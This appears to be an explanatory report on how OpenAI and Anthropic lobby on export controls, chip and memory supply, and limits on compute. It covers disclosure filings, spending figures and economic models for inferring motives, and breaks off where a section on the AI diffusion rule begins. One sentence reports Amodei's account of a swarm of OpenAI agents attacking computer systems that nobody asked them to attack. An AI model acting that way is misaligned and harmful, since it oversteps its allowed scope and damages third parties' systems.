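# How OpenAI and Anthropic lobby on controls over their own hardware supply

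## The labs, the hardware they need and the rules that govern it

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that develop frontier artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it in San Francisco in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. It has since become a business, which Altman leads as chief executive and a non-profit foundation controls. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded it in 2021 with several colleagues who had also left OpenAI, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. Both are safety-minded labs in the sense that they say advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that reducing this risk is part of their purpose, whether or not their conduct matches that aim.

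Both companies also need enormous quantities of hardware, and governments have begun to decide who may have it. The companies lobby legislators and officials on these rules through their own staff and hired firms. In 2025 and 2026, the debates in Washington covered data centres in the Gulf states, priority for American chip buyers, tariffs, memory from Chinese suppliers, three bills on chip exports, chip sales to China, and limits on the labs' own computing. The companies' positions depend a good deal on the rule and where in the supply chain it applies. They warn about AI, which might lead them to welcome rules that slow it down, but they are also short of chips, which might lead them to resist such rules.

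### Why compute limits what a lab can build

People in the industry use the word compute for computing power and for the hardware that supplies it. A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. By a common rule of thumb, each token of training text (a word or part of a word) costs about six arithmetic operations per parameter, so that

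training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens of text would take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The run would last about 104 days on 10,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about ten days on 100,000 such chips. A lab with more chips can therefore train the same model sooner or a much larger one in the same time.

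Language models have improved fairly predictably as developers have used more compute to train them. Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's prediction error fell as a power of the compute used to train it, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut the error by roughly 11 per cent. Small reductions in error have accompanied large gains in what models can do. Several of the paper's researchers, including Amodei, later founded Anthropic. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that scaling laws now had more than a decade of evidence behind them, and that another year or two of the same would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

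A lab needs chips to train models, serve paying customers, run the experiments that lead to the next model, and do safety research on large models. If it runs short, it must take chips from one use to supply another, which is why the labs order so far ahead of their income. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, and that October Anthropic said it would expand its use of Google's chips to as many as a million. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, conceded that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird, and explained it by a belief that AI must become cheap and plentiful for everyone to prosper from it.

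### The supply chain, from machines to data centres

Neither lab makes its own chips, and both rent much of their computing from other companies. A rule that applies to a Dutch toolmaker or a Korean memory firm can therefore affect both labs even if it doesn't mention them.

The chain begins with chipmaking equipment. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on silicon wafers. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are the leading makers of tools that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. This stage is an attractive place for a government to intervene because a few firms in three allied countries dominate it.

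Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all the AI chips that American firms design, with Samsung and Intel well behind. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins a processor and its memory on one base. For much of 2023 to 2025, its packaging lines could not keep up with orders.

Accelerators are chips built for AI calculations. Nvidia dominates the market with its graphics processing units (GPUs), and AMD competes with it directly. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, and Google's are called TPUs. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. OpenAI has relied mostly on Nvidia and signed supply deals with AMD and Broadcom in 2025. China's leading designer, Huawei, is far smaller in this market. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic relies on an analysis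 that puts Huawei's total computing capacity at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

An accelerator is of little use without memory. DRAM, the working memory of computers, stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip must refresh it many times a second, and the data is lost when the power goes off. Ordinary DRAM sits on modules some distance from the processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of eight to sixteen thin layers of DRAM, joined by vertical wires, that sits right beside the accelerator and connects to it through a thousand or more wires.

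The gain is in the speed of transfer. To produce a token, a model has to read its parameters out of memory. If a model has 100 billion of them at one byte each, and the accelerator reads 8 terabytes a second, one pass takes 12.5 milliseconds. A single user then cannot get more than 80 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. (Serving many users in one pass spreads the cost, which is how the labs make it pay.)

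Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron make nearly all the world's HBM and most of its DRAM. They produce both on the same kind of wafer. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM takes about three times as much wafer as ordinary memory for the same number of bits, so each bit of HBM gained by moving wafers means about three fewer bits of ordinary DRAM. AI demand therefore affects the memory supply of phone and car makers, even those that have never bought an accelerator. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, connects HBM demand with shortages across industries and also raises the risk of overcapacity later. That risk gives memory firms, which have been through several gluts, a reason to build cautiously.

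Server makers such as Taiwan's Foxconn and Quanta and America's Dell and Supermicro put accelerators into racks with ordinary processors, ordinary DRAM and storage, so servers need ordinary DRAM as well as the memory built into the accelerators. The racks go into data centres, most of which belong to large cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle) or to specialists such as CoreWeave. Electricity is the scarce input for these data centres. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warned in July that permitting and other regulation threatened America's ability to meet the energy demand of large AI data centres.

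Of these pressures, memory is the best documented in late 2026. The scarcest input limits the number of working systems, so a lab gains nothing from extra TSMC wafers if its supplier cannot get HBM, or from extra accelerators if it lacks the power to run them.

### Kinds of hardware control

A hardware control is any rule on who may buy, sell, import or install AI hardware. The oldest are export controls, which require a government licence to sell a product to certain countries or buyers. According to CNAS, the US began controlling exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2019 and of AI chips to American adversaries in 2022, and tightened the controls in each of the next three years. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration capped exports of compute to most countries, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule.

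Washington has since considered quite different kinds of controls. Priority rules would make chip sellers serve American customers before certain foreign ones. Under allocation, the government decides whose orders come first, which the president can already do for some purposes under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Tariffs tax imports, and component bans forbid the use of parts from Chinese makers. Licences for data centres abroad govern where American chips may run, even when an American company operates the data centre. Limits on computing at home could include a cap on the size of training runs, a compulsory pause, or a ban on new data centres.

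| Control | Whom it binds first | Effect on a US lab's own supply |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on China | Chinese buyers and their suppliers | Raises it or leaves it unchanged |
| Priority for American buyers | Chip sellers | Raises it |
| Government allocation | Chip and memory makers | Raises it for favoured buyers, lowers it for the rest |
| Bans on Chinese components | American buyers | Lowers it, above all in a shortage |
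| Tariffs | Importers | Lowers it by raising costs; new factories at home might offset this later |
| Licences for data centres abroad | Cloud companies and host countries | Lowers it for a lab that wants to build there |
| Limits on computing at home | The labs | Lowers it |

The entries are inferences from how the supply chain works, and some depend on circumstances. A ban on selling accelerators to China helps American labs if wafers or HBM are the scarce input, because every chip that Nvidia does not make for a Chinese customer leaves material for one that an American lab can buy. The ban does not help a lab that is waiting for electricity. Controls on chipmaking equipment hold back China's accelerators, but they also hold back its memory makers, which may keep memory prices higher for everyone, including American labs, when DRAM is short. A cap on exports to the Gulf hurts a lab that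 plans a data centre there and may slightly help a rival that does not.

### What OpenAI says about racing and security

Racing means developing AI faster than one thinks safe because a rival might get there first. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become a race that left no time for precautions. It defined AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

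This was an unusual promise for a company, though it left OpenAI a lot of room. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival shared its values and took enough care, and the promise did not cover rivals it thought reckless, which are the ones it would be most tempted to race. The Charter also contained a reason to acquire hardware. According to the Charter, OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence on how AGI affects society, because advocacy alone would be insufficient.

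Altman's five principles of April 2026 do not include the promise to step aside. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer do so, though Altman did not revoke the promise. He wrote instead that there would be periods when OpenAI needed to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is a weaker commitment because it specifies no trigger and does not benefit any competitor.

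Two months later Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI efforts and slow frontier development when necessary (*Built for broad benefit*, 2026). One reason they gave was that the incentives of commercial and national competition "are hard to escape". In the same document they made an automated AI researcher one of OpenAI's three main goals and expected that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. In July Altman told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By September OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements tied to what models can do, which Lehane (2026) called for on its behalf in *The AI policy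 window is open. We need to act*.

OpenAI treats national security mainly as a matter of what models might help people do. Its June 2026 policy agenda describes frontier safety as a national security issue because of cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (OpenAI, 2026). The agenda supports "predictable tax and incentive frameworks" in a section on data centres, but does not mention chips or export controls. OpenAI called the agenda "not exhaustive", so the omission is only weak evidence that OpenAI is indifferent to them.

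### What Anthropic says

Anthropic has written about chips at length, but *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), its founding statement on AI races, had little to do with hardware policy. It warned that rapid progress might set off competitive races in which corporations or nations deployed untrustworthy AI systems. It also argued that serious safety research needs access to the most capable models, because some dangers appear only in them and some methods work only on them. Anthropic therefore planned to build such models while adding as little as it could to the overall pace of AI progress.

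China later became central to Anthropic's argument. In June 2025 Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House of Representatives committee that the United States must act decisively to win the AI race, and that winning was necessary but not sufficient. In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called chips and chipmaking tools "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI" and compared selling them to China's Communist Party with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In May, in a paper on where the two countries might stand by 2028, Anthropic again argued that democracies must lead, that compute is the most important ingredient, and that American export controls have helped to preserve the lead. In his June essay Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries, and he praised two pending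 export-control bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH.

Anthropic's position on the speed of AI development has changed considerably in a short time. In January Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". Scientific American reports that Anthropic later said the world would be better off if it could slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced models. Then in September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that the labs must slow down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each lab, to which Anthropic committed on its own; common limits among companies in democratic countries; and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian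 governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman agreed that development needs to slow.

Amodei wrote in the September plan that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". On 6 December he ruled out a pause by the American industry alone. He put the chances of China joining a global pause at "very low", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), but added that "we should try".

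### How racing can be dangerous and America still has to lead

These statements don't necessarily contradict each other, partly because of the choice each company faces. If safety research needs frontier models, and only a leading company can influence how the industry behaves, then a careful lab that drops out gives up both the research and the influence, and leaves frontier development to others. OpenAI made the point about influence in its Charter, and Anthropic made the point about research in its *Core Views*.

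Amodei gave the fullest version of the argument about countries in January. He argued that if one company stops, others will build the same thing nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stops, authoritarian governments will carry on and nobody can make them halt. An autocracy with powerful AI could make repression permanent at home and overwhelm other countries' defences, and its early lead might keep growing because each generation of AI helps to build the next. If the democracies stopped alone, they would therefore leave the technology to worse governments. But if they deny China the chips, they gain a lead wide enough to let them build carefully and still finish first.

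On this view, a close race is dangerous and a large lead is the way to avoid one. The reasoning is coherent, but whether it works depends on the size of the lead. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones, while Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to make models safe. A lead of several months does not allow for a delay that long. Either the gap has to widen, which is what he wants from tighter controls, or China has to slow down as well. His December forecast included some of both. AsiaOne reports that he thought the more likely course was a general slowdown, in which export measures constrain China while its government, afraid of what AI might do to the Party, restrains its own developers.

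The main objection is that nothing in the argument requires the leader to use the buffer to slow down. Export controls on China do not affect competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each of them can use a national lead to move faster against the other two. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes on AI as thezvi, agrees with Amodei about export controls but reads Amodei's January essay as a commitment to racing, since it rules out doing much else. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin also thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

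Amodei's answer was that a common legal framework would deal with the race among companies in democracies, but he also reported that American policymakers had largely rejected even Anthropic's modest proposals. The buffer would exist as soon as the controls took hold, but the law meant to make companies use it well did not exist. In a July petition for an international framework, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies similarly acknowledged that no single lab is in a position to slow down by itself, Axios reported. The September proposals partly meet the objection because they specify what the time is for. Anthropic admitted evaluators on its own, which means giving up some secrecy and convenience but does not reduce its supply of chips.

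Critics also object to the tone. Mowshowitz thinks such an adversarial framing makes good outcomes less likely, and a global slowdown needs China's agreement most of all. The reaction in Beijing gives his view some support. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from a newspaper under Communist Party control, attributes the September appeals to a wish for market dominance and points out that the same firms were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares. An article in a state newspaper is poor evidence of Amodei's motives, but it is better evidence of how the Chinese government wants its public to understand an American call for restraint that comes with a chip embargo.

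The labs' statements alone cannot easily dispel the suspicion, because the argument for leading supports a hardware policy that a lab with no interest in safety would also like, with few chips for China and plenty at home. When Anthropic supports export controls on China, it may be acting on principle, on interest or on both, and observers cannot tell which from its support alone. They can learn more from disputes in which a lab's stated principle and its commercial interest conflict. These are most likely to be in the lower rows of the table, where a ban on Chinese memory, a licence for a data centre in the Gulf or a limit on training at home might serve the security or caution that the labs call for but would leave them with less hardware.

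## What lobbying filings show and what can be inferred from them

Observers need to know what a lab asked the government to do before they can learn anything from a dispute in which the lab's principles and interests conflict. In the United States, the main official record consists of the reports that lobbyists and their employers file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. These reports are good evidence of which subjects a company paid people to raise and roughly what it spent, but poor evidence of what those people wanted. Readers have to combine them with letters, testimony and public statements, and then judge how much a position reveals about the motive behind it.

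### Who has to register

*Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, 2025) defines a lobbyist as someone whom a client employs or pays, who makes more than one lobbying contact, and who spends at least 20 per cent of their working time for that client on lobbying over any three months. A lobbying contact is a call, letter, email or conversation with a covered official, made to influence policy on the client's behalf. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, the political leadership of the departments, and generals and admirals. Most career civil servants are not covered, so a company can discuss a chip licence with a career official at the Commerce Department without making a lobbying contact.

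A company with its own lobbyists must register once it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbying firm must register separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500. Both have 45 days to register. According to *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* by GAO, Congress's auditor, they register on a form called the LD-1. They must then file a quarterly activity report, the LD-2, and a separate report on political contributions, the LD-203.

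The 20 per cent test leaves a large gap. In an example from the official guidance, one lawyer at a firm spends 15 per cent of her time for a client on lobbying and does contact officials, while a colleague spends 25 per cent but contacts nobody. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm doesn't register, however much the client pays. The same test leaves out most chief executives. Unless lobbying takes up a fifth of Altman's time, OpenAI need not list him as a lobbyist, and the public learns of meetings such as his White House talks on pacing AI only if he or somebody else mentions them. (The cost of his lobbying still belongs in OpenAI's total, because a registered company counts the work of all its employees.)

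The Act also exempts testimony to congressional committees and comments an agency has publicly invited. These exemptions matter less because both kinds of document are usually public and state a position more clearly than any filing.

### What the quarterly report contains and omits

An LD-2 is due 20 days after the quarter ends. A company reports its total lobbying expenses, and a lobbying firm reports its income from the client, both rounded to the nearest $10,000. The rest of the form has a page for each general issue area, which the filer picks from a list of three-letter codes such as CPI for the computer industry or TRD for trade. On each page the filer describes the specific issues, ticks the houses of Congress and agencies that its lobbyists contacted, and names the lobbyists. The statute requires bill numbers "to the maximum extent practicable".

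The form has no field for which side the filer took. Some filers state it anyway. Congress.wiki's *2025 fourth_quarter Filing*, for example, reproduces a report whose filer "Lobbied in support of" a ban on stock trading by members of Congress. OpenAI and Anthropic usually don't state their positions. Filers also don't have to disclose their arguments, the officials they met, the dates, or how much they spent on each issue. Websites that rank a company's issues by spending therefore have to assume how the money was split. Congress.wiki's *Anthropic, PBC* divides each filing's total evenly among its issues, so one phone call about one bill can count as much as a three-month campaign about another.

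A lab's own reports can omit subjects that an outside firm raised for it, because each hired firm files its own report and lists its own lobbyists. Akin Gump, a large Washington law firm, registered separately for OpenAI. Anthropic hired Aquia Group, which reported $240,000 over four filings up to January 2026 and listed among its issues the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American chip buyers priority.

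Lobbying through trade associations is even harder to trace to a company. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2009) requires a company to ask each association it belongs to what share of its dues pays for lobbying, and to add that amount to its own total. The company's report then includes the money but not the bills the association lobbied on, which appear in the association's own report. The association need not reveal which member asked it to act. It normally has to identify a member as an affiliate only if the member contributes more than $5,000 to lobbying in a quarter and helps direct the work. Even then, a membership list on the association's website is enough unless the member controls the lobbying. An association can therefore oppose a bill on one member's behalf without the bill appearing in that member's filings.

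### An OpenAI filing and an Anthropic filing, line by line

OpenAI discloses very little. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, lists $890,000 in expenses, four lobbyists and three issue areas. Under the computer industry, OpenAI listed "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright" and reported contacting both houses of Congress and the White House. Under copyright, it listed AI and copyright and reported contacting only Congress. Under science and technology, it repeated the first list with privacy in place of copyright, and added the Departments of Commerce and Labor to its contacts.

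OpenAI named no bill, although the GAIN AI Act was before Congress that autumn. It also did not mention export controls, semiconductors, memory, tariffs or supply chains. "Cloud computing and infrastructure" could cover any of these subjects, or none. OpenAI's contact with the Commerce Department doesn't show whether it lobbied on them, because the department runs export controls and chip tariff investigations but also works on AI standards. OpenAI's lobbyists may have kept to general subjects, or OpenAI may have interpreted the duty to list bills loosely. Its next report appears to have been no more specific. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, lists the topics for the first quarter of 2026 as AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy.

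Anthropic discloses far more. In Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of that year, the company used seven issue areas and made 25 entries under the computer industry alone. Six of them bear on hardware:

- a general entry on export controls and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs;
- the docket of the AI diffusion rule, the Biden administration's cap on compute exports;
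- the MATCH Act;
- the AI OVERWATCH Act;
- the Chip Security Act;
- the NDAA for 2027, the yearly defence policy bill, with export controls and the renewal of the Defense Production Act among the provisions of interest.

Anthropic reported contacts with both houses, the White House, Commerce and the Treasury on these subjects.

Several of these entries are easy to misread. As a buyer of hardware, Anthropic might care about the renewal of the Defense Production Act because of the president's allocation powers. It might also care because the Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', and Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon about the use of its models. The "Supply Chain Risk" entry comes from the same dispute and refers to Anthropic itself as a supplier to the armed forces, not to its hardware supply. It is listed beside procurement and acceptable use, which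 Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) identifies as central to the dispute.

Anthropic's earlier report, for the first quarter, did list an entry on the AI supply chain, "Artificial Intelligence Supply Chain, Interconnection, Permitting" (Anthropic, 2026). Interconnection means joining a data centre to the electricity grid, so the entry may refer to transformers and turbines as much as to chips. In the second quarter, Anthropic dropped the entry and added the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the two departments. Both reports include the docket of the rescinded diffusion rule. Anthropic may still have been discussing what should replace the rule, or its staff may have carried the line over from one report to the next.

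| Subject | OpenAI, fourth quarter of 2025 | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | No entry | General entry, diffusion rule, NDAA |
| Semiconductor bills | No entry | MATCH, AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security |
| Memory | No entry | No entry |
| Tariffs | No entry | No entry |
| Supply chains | No entry | Only "Supply Chain Risk", beside Pentagon procurement |
| Data centres and power | "Cloud computing and infrastructure" | "Energy Infrastructure" |

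Neither lab filed a page under the trade code, where an importer's lobbyist would normally report work on tariffs. Anthropic's NDAA entry could still cover a ban on Chinese memory, because Congress often attaches such measures to the defence bill and "national security" would adequately describe one.

### What the labs have spent

By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending more than five times as much on lobbying as at the start of 2025, while OpenAI's spending had roughly doubled. Anthropic's figures up to early 2026 come from Legilist, a website that copies the filings. OpenAI's come from its own report and several secondary sources, including Legis1 for the third quarter of 2025. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026), an article for The Next Web, gives both companies' figures for the second quarter of 2026.

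| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | $360,000 | $560,000 |
| 2025, second | $920,000 | $620,000 |
| 2025, third | $1,010,000 | $920,000 |
| 2025, fourth | $840,000 | $890,000 |
| 2026, first | $1,560,000 | $1,020,000 |
| 2026, second | $1,970,000 | $1,200,000 |

The least reliable figure is OpenAI's $620,000, which comes from an anonymous website, Ithildin, but it is consistent with Stan's observation that OpenAI's spending nearly doubled over the following year. On these figures, the labs spent almost the same in 2025, $3.13 million for Anthropic and $2.99 million for OpenAI. Anthropic then pulled ahead, spending more in six months of 2026 than in all of 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) also notes.

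The count for the third quarter of 2026 is harder to use. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 22 per cent above the second quarter. POGO later changed the rise to 23 per cent. Either figure implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Stan's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.42 million ($3.17 million for the two labs and $1.25 million for Nvidia), which is about $1.7 million less.

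Double-counted fees to outside firms are the most likely explanation. A company must include what it pays hired lobbyists in its own total, and the hired firms report the same money as income. Anyone who adds up both sets of reports counts those fees twice. Ithildin does this for OpenAI. It adds the fees of three firms to the about $5.01 million that OpenAI itself reported from late 2023 to 2025, for a total of $6.95 million. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* probably does the same, since it puts Anthropic's lobbying spending at $1.18 million and $1.1 million for the last two quarters of 2025, when Anthropic reported $1.01 million and $840,000.

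Stan's figures for Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, match the labs' own totals, which should include outside fees once. The size of the gap suggests that POGO counted those fees twice. If it did, the $7.5 million overstates what the three companies spent, though the upward trend could still be real. Comparing POGO's third-quarter figure with Stan's second-quarter figure would show a 70 per cent increase, mostly because of the change in method.

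The sums are moderate by Washington standards. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026, Semafor). A lab that plans to spend billions on compute can afford a few million dollars of lobbying whether or not it cares much about a given bill.

The totals don't show how much the companies spent lobbying on hardware. The form gives one sum for everything from export controls to children's online safety, and Anthropic's spending jumped in the quarter when it was in a dispute with the Pentagon. The totals also don't show whether the companies lobbied for or against a measure. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Lobbying totals can't establish that, and Anthropic's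 public support for export-control bills is evidence against it.

### From a position to a motive

Suppose other documents do show which side a lab took. Economists have several tools for judging what the choice reveals. Paul Samuelson supplied the oldest in 1938 with the theory of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. If a shopper buys basket x at prices at which basket y costs no more, the shopper has revealed a preference for x over y. In symbols, x is revealed preferred to y if the shopper chooses x when

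p · x ≥ p · y,

where p stands for the prices. A consistent shopper will then never choose y when x is also affordable.

A lobbying position is evidence of a lab's priorities only if the lab had to give up something it wanted. A lab that had no wish to sell in China gives up nothing by supporting fewer chips for China, so its support reveals little about how it would trade safety against supply. Inferring priorities also requires some knowledge of what the lab believed. A lab might oppose a ban on Chinese memory because it wants cheap memory, or because it thinks the ban would do nothing for security. It would lobby the same way in either case, and only its reasoning or its conduct in another dispute could distinguish the two motives.

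What a lab says about its motives is usually cheap talk, the economists' term for statements that are free to make and bind nobody. Cheap talk can still carry information. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that the amount depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's. In their standard example, only the speaker knows the truth, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The listener wants to take an action equal to that number, while the speaker wants the listener's action to be higher by a fixed amount b.

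For chips, the number could be how strict an export control should be. The lab knows the right answer and the legislator doesn't, but the lab always wants a rule stricter by b = 0.1. The legislator can't trust exact figures from the lab, because the lab would exaggerate if they were believed. At most, the lab can credibly convey whether the number is above or below 0.3. If the number is exactly 0.3, the lab wants 0.4 and is indifferent between the legislator's two possible responses, 0.15 after a "low" message and 0.65 after a "high" one, because each is 0.25 away. If b is a quarter or more, the legislator can learn nothing from what the lab says. Warnings from an interested company are therefore more useful on broad questions than on the exact terms of a bill.

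Costly signals can convey more. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains why with a model in which employers cannot observe ability. Able workers are worth a wage of 2 and less able workers a wage of 1. An amount of education y costs less able workers y and able workers half as much. If employers pay the higher wage to anyone with education above some level between 1 and 2, only able workers gain by reaching it. Employers can then use education to tell the two groups apart, even if it teaches them nothing.

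The signal must impose a greater net loss on those who lack the quality than on those who have it. Support for a rule that takes hardware away can meet this condition. A principled lab and a selfish one would lose the same chips, but the principled lab values the safety or security the rule provides, so its net loss is smaller. The signal is weaker if the lab expects the bill to fail, or if it gains enough goodwill from customers and staff to offset the loss.

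Bruce Yandle described a further difficulty in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists in the American South supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers profited from the same laws, which removed their legal competitors for a day each week, while the Baptists supplied a respectable public argument. Yandle argued that rules tend to last when they serve both groups. A lab that supports chip controls may be Baptist and bootlegger at once, sincerely afraid of what China might do with accelerators and glad to have fewer rival buyers. Selfish labs can support sensible export controls, so a lab's selfish motives are not evidence for or against the rule.

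### A worked example

The effect of a choice on an observer's opinion can be put in numbers. The ones here are pure invention, and they serve only to show the arithmetic. Start with even odds that a lab acts on principle, as against acting only on self-interest. Bayes' rule says that the odds after seeing a choice equal the odds before it, multiplied by

P(choice | principled) ÷ P(choice | self-interested).

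Suppose a lab is equally likely to be principled or self-interested. If a rule would also help the lab, a principled lab would back it 90 per cent of the time and a self-interested one 70 per cent. The lab's support then multiplies the odds that it acts on principle by 90/70, or about 1.29, and raises the probability from 50 to 56 per cent. If the rule would instead hurt the lab, a principled lab would back it 60 per cent of the time and a self-interested one only 10 per cent. Support then multiplies the odds by 6 and raises the probability from 50 to 86 per cent. If the lab declines to back the harmful rule, the probability falls to 31 per cent, but this doesn't prove the lab is self-interested, since 40 per cent of principled labs would also decline.

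About seven endorsements of rules that help a lab would provide as much evidence as one endorsement of a rule that hurts it, but only if the seven were independent. Such endorsements seldom are. A lab that supports three export-control bills for the same reason has made something closer to one choice than three.

The result also depends on how much a lab expects to lose by supporting the rule. If a self-interested lab thought the costly rule had no chance of passing and liked the publicity, it might support the rule 40 per cent of the time instead of 10. Support would then raise the probability that the lab is principled only to 60 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic are also companies of thousands of people with mixed motives, so the percentages are better read as a measure of how much weight a lab gives to principle when acting on it is expensive.

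Doubt about what the lab did also weakens the inference, and the quality of the evidence can matter as much as how costly the choice was. Suppose the only evidence that a lab backed the costly rule is a news story based on unnamed officials. Such a story might appear 80 per cent of the time if the lab had backed the rule and 20 per cent of the time if it had not. It would then appear for 56 per cent of principled labs and 26 per cent of self-interested ones, and would raise the probability that the lab is principled to 68 per cent instead of 86.

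### Four grades of evidence

Evidence about a lab's part in a dispute falls into four grades, from direct lobbying at the top to no record at the bottom. Press accounts based on unnamed sources can supply evidence of any grade, but they deserve less weight, as in the example above.

Direct lobbying means that the lab, or a firm it pays, presented a position directly to the government. A signed letter, testimony or a formal comment to an agency can show both that the lab lobbied and which side it took. An LD-2 entry shows only that the lab lobbied on a subject, so a public statement is needed to establish its position. Anthropic's entries on the MATCH and AI OVERWATCH Acts count as evidence of direct lobbying for the bills because Amodei praised both in a June essay, during the quarter the filing covers. Without the essay, the entries would be equally consistent with lobbying against them.

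Lobbying through an association is weaker evidence of what any one member wants. Associations often adopt positions that matter to their largest or most affected members, while others go along or ignore the issue. A member that keeps paying dues and doesn't object bears some responsibility for the result, but its silence falls well short of an endorsement. If a member dissociates itself from a position, as Anthropic did with an Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) letter on chip bills, that position is no longer evidence of what the member wants.

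Silence means a lab took no public position in a dispute where it had a clear stake and an occasion to speak, for example because rivals had taken sides or reporters had asked. Press reports of OpenAI's silence on chip sales to China are of this grade. A silent lab may be indifferent or divided, fear offending a supplier or the White House, or prefer to make its case in private. Its silence shows that it did not think the principle was worth a public statement, which is informative if it has strongly defended the same principle in public elsewhere.

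"No record" means that no filing, statement or credible report connects the lab with the dispute. This is stronger evidence that the lab did not lobby when lobbying would probably have left a record. Anthropic lists bills by number in its filings, even one on workforce transparency, so the lack of any entry on memory or tariffs is modest evidence that its own lobbyists did not work on those subjects. OpenAI's entries are so broad that its staff could have spent the whole quarter on chip tariffs and filed the same report.

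## The AI diffusion rule and data centres in the Gulf

A week before it left office, the Biden administration issued an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each gave their views on the rule in writing, and they asked for nearly opposite things. By the end of July the Trump administration had dropped the rule, OpenAI had joined a very large data centre project in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Amodei had told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek money from the Gulf states.

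### Three tiers and a worldwide licence

Earlier American controls on AI chips had applied to a list of countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send an advanced chip anywhere in the world, and then set out who could do without one. (The Bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

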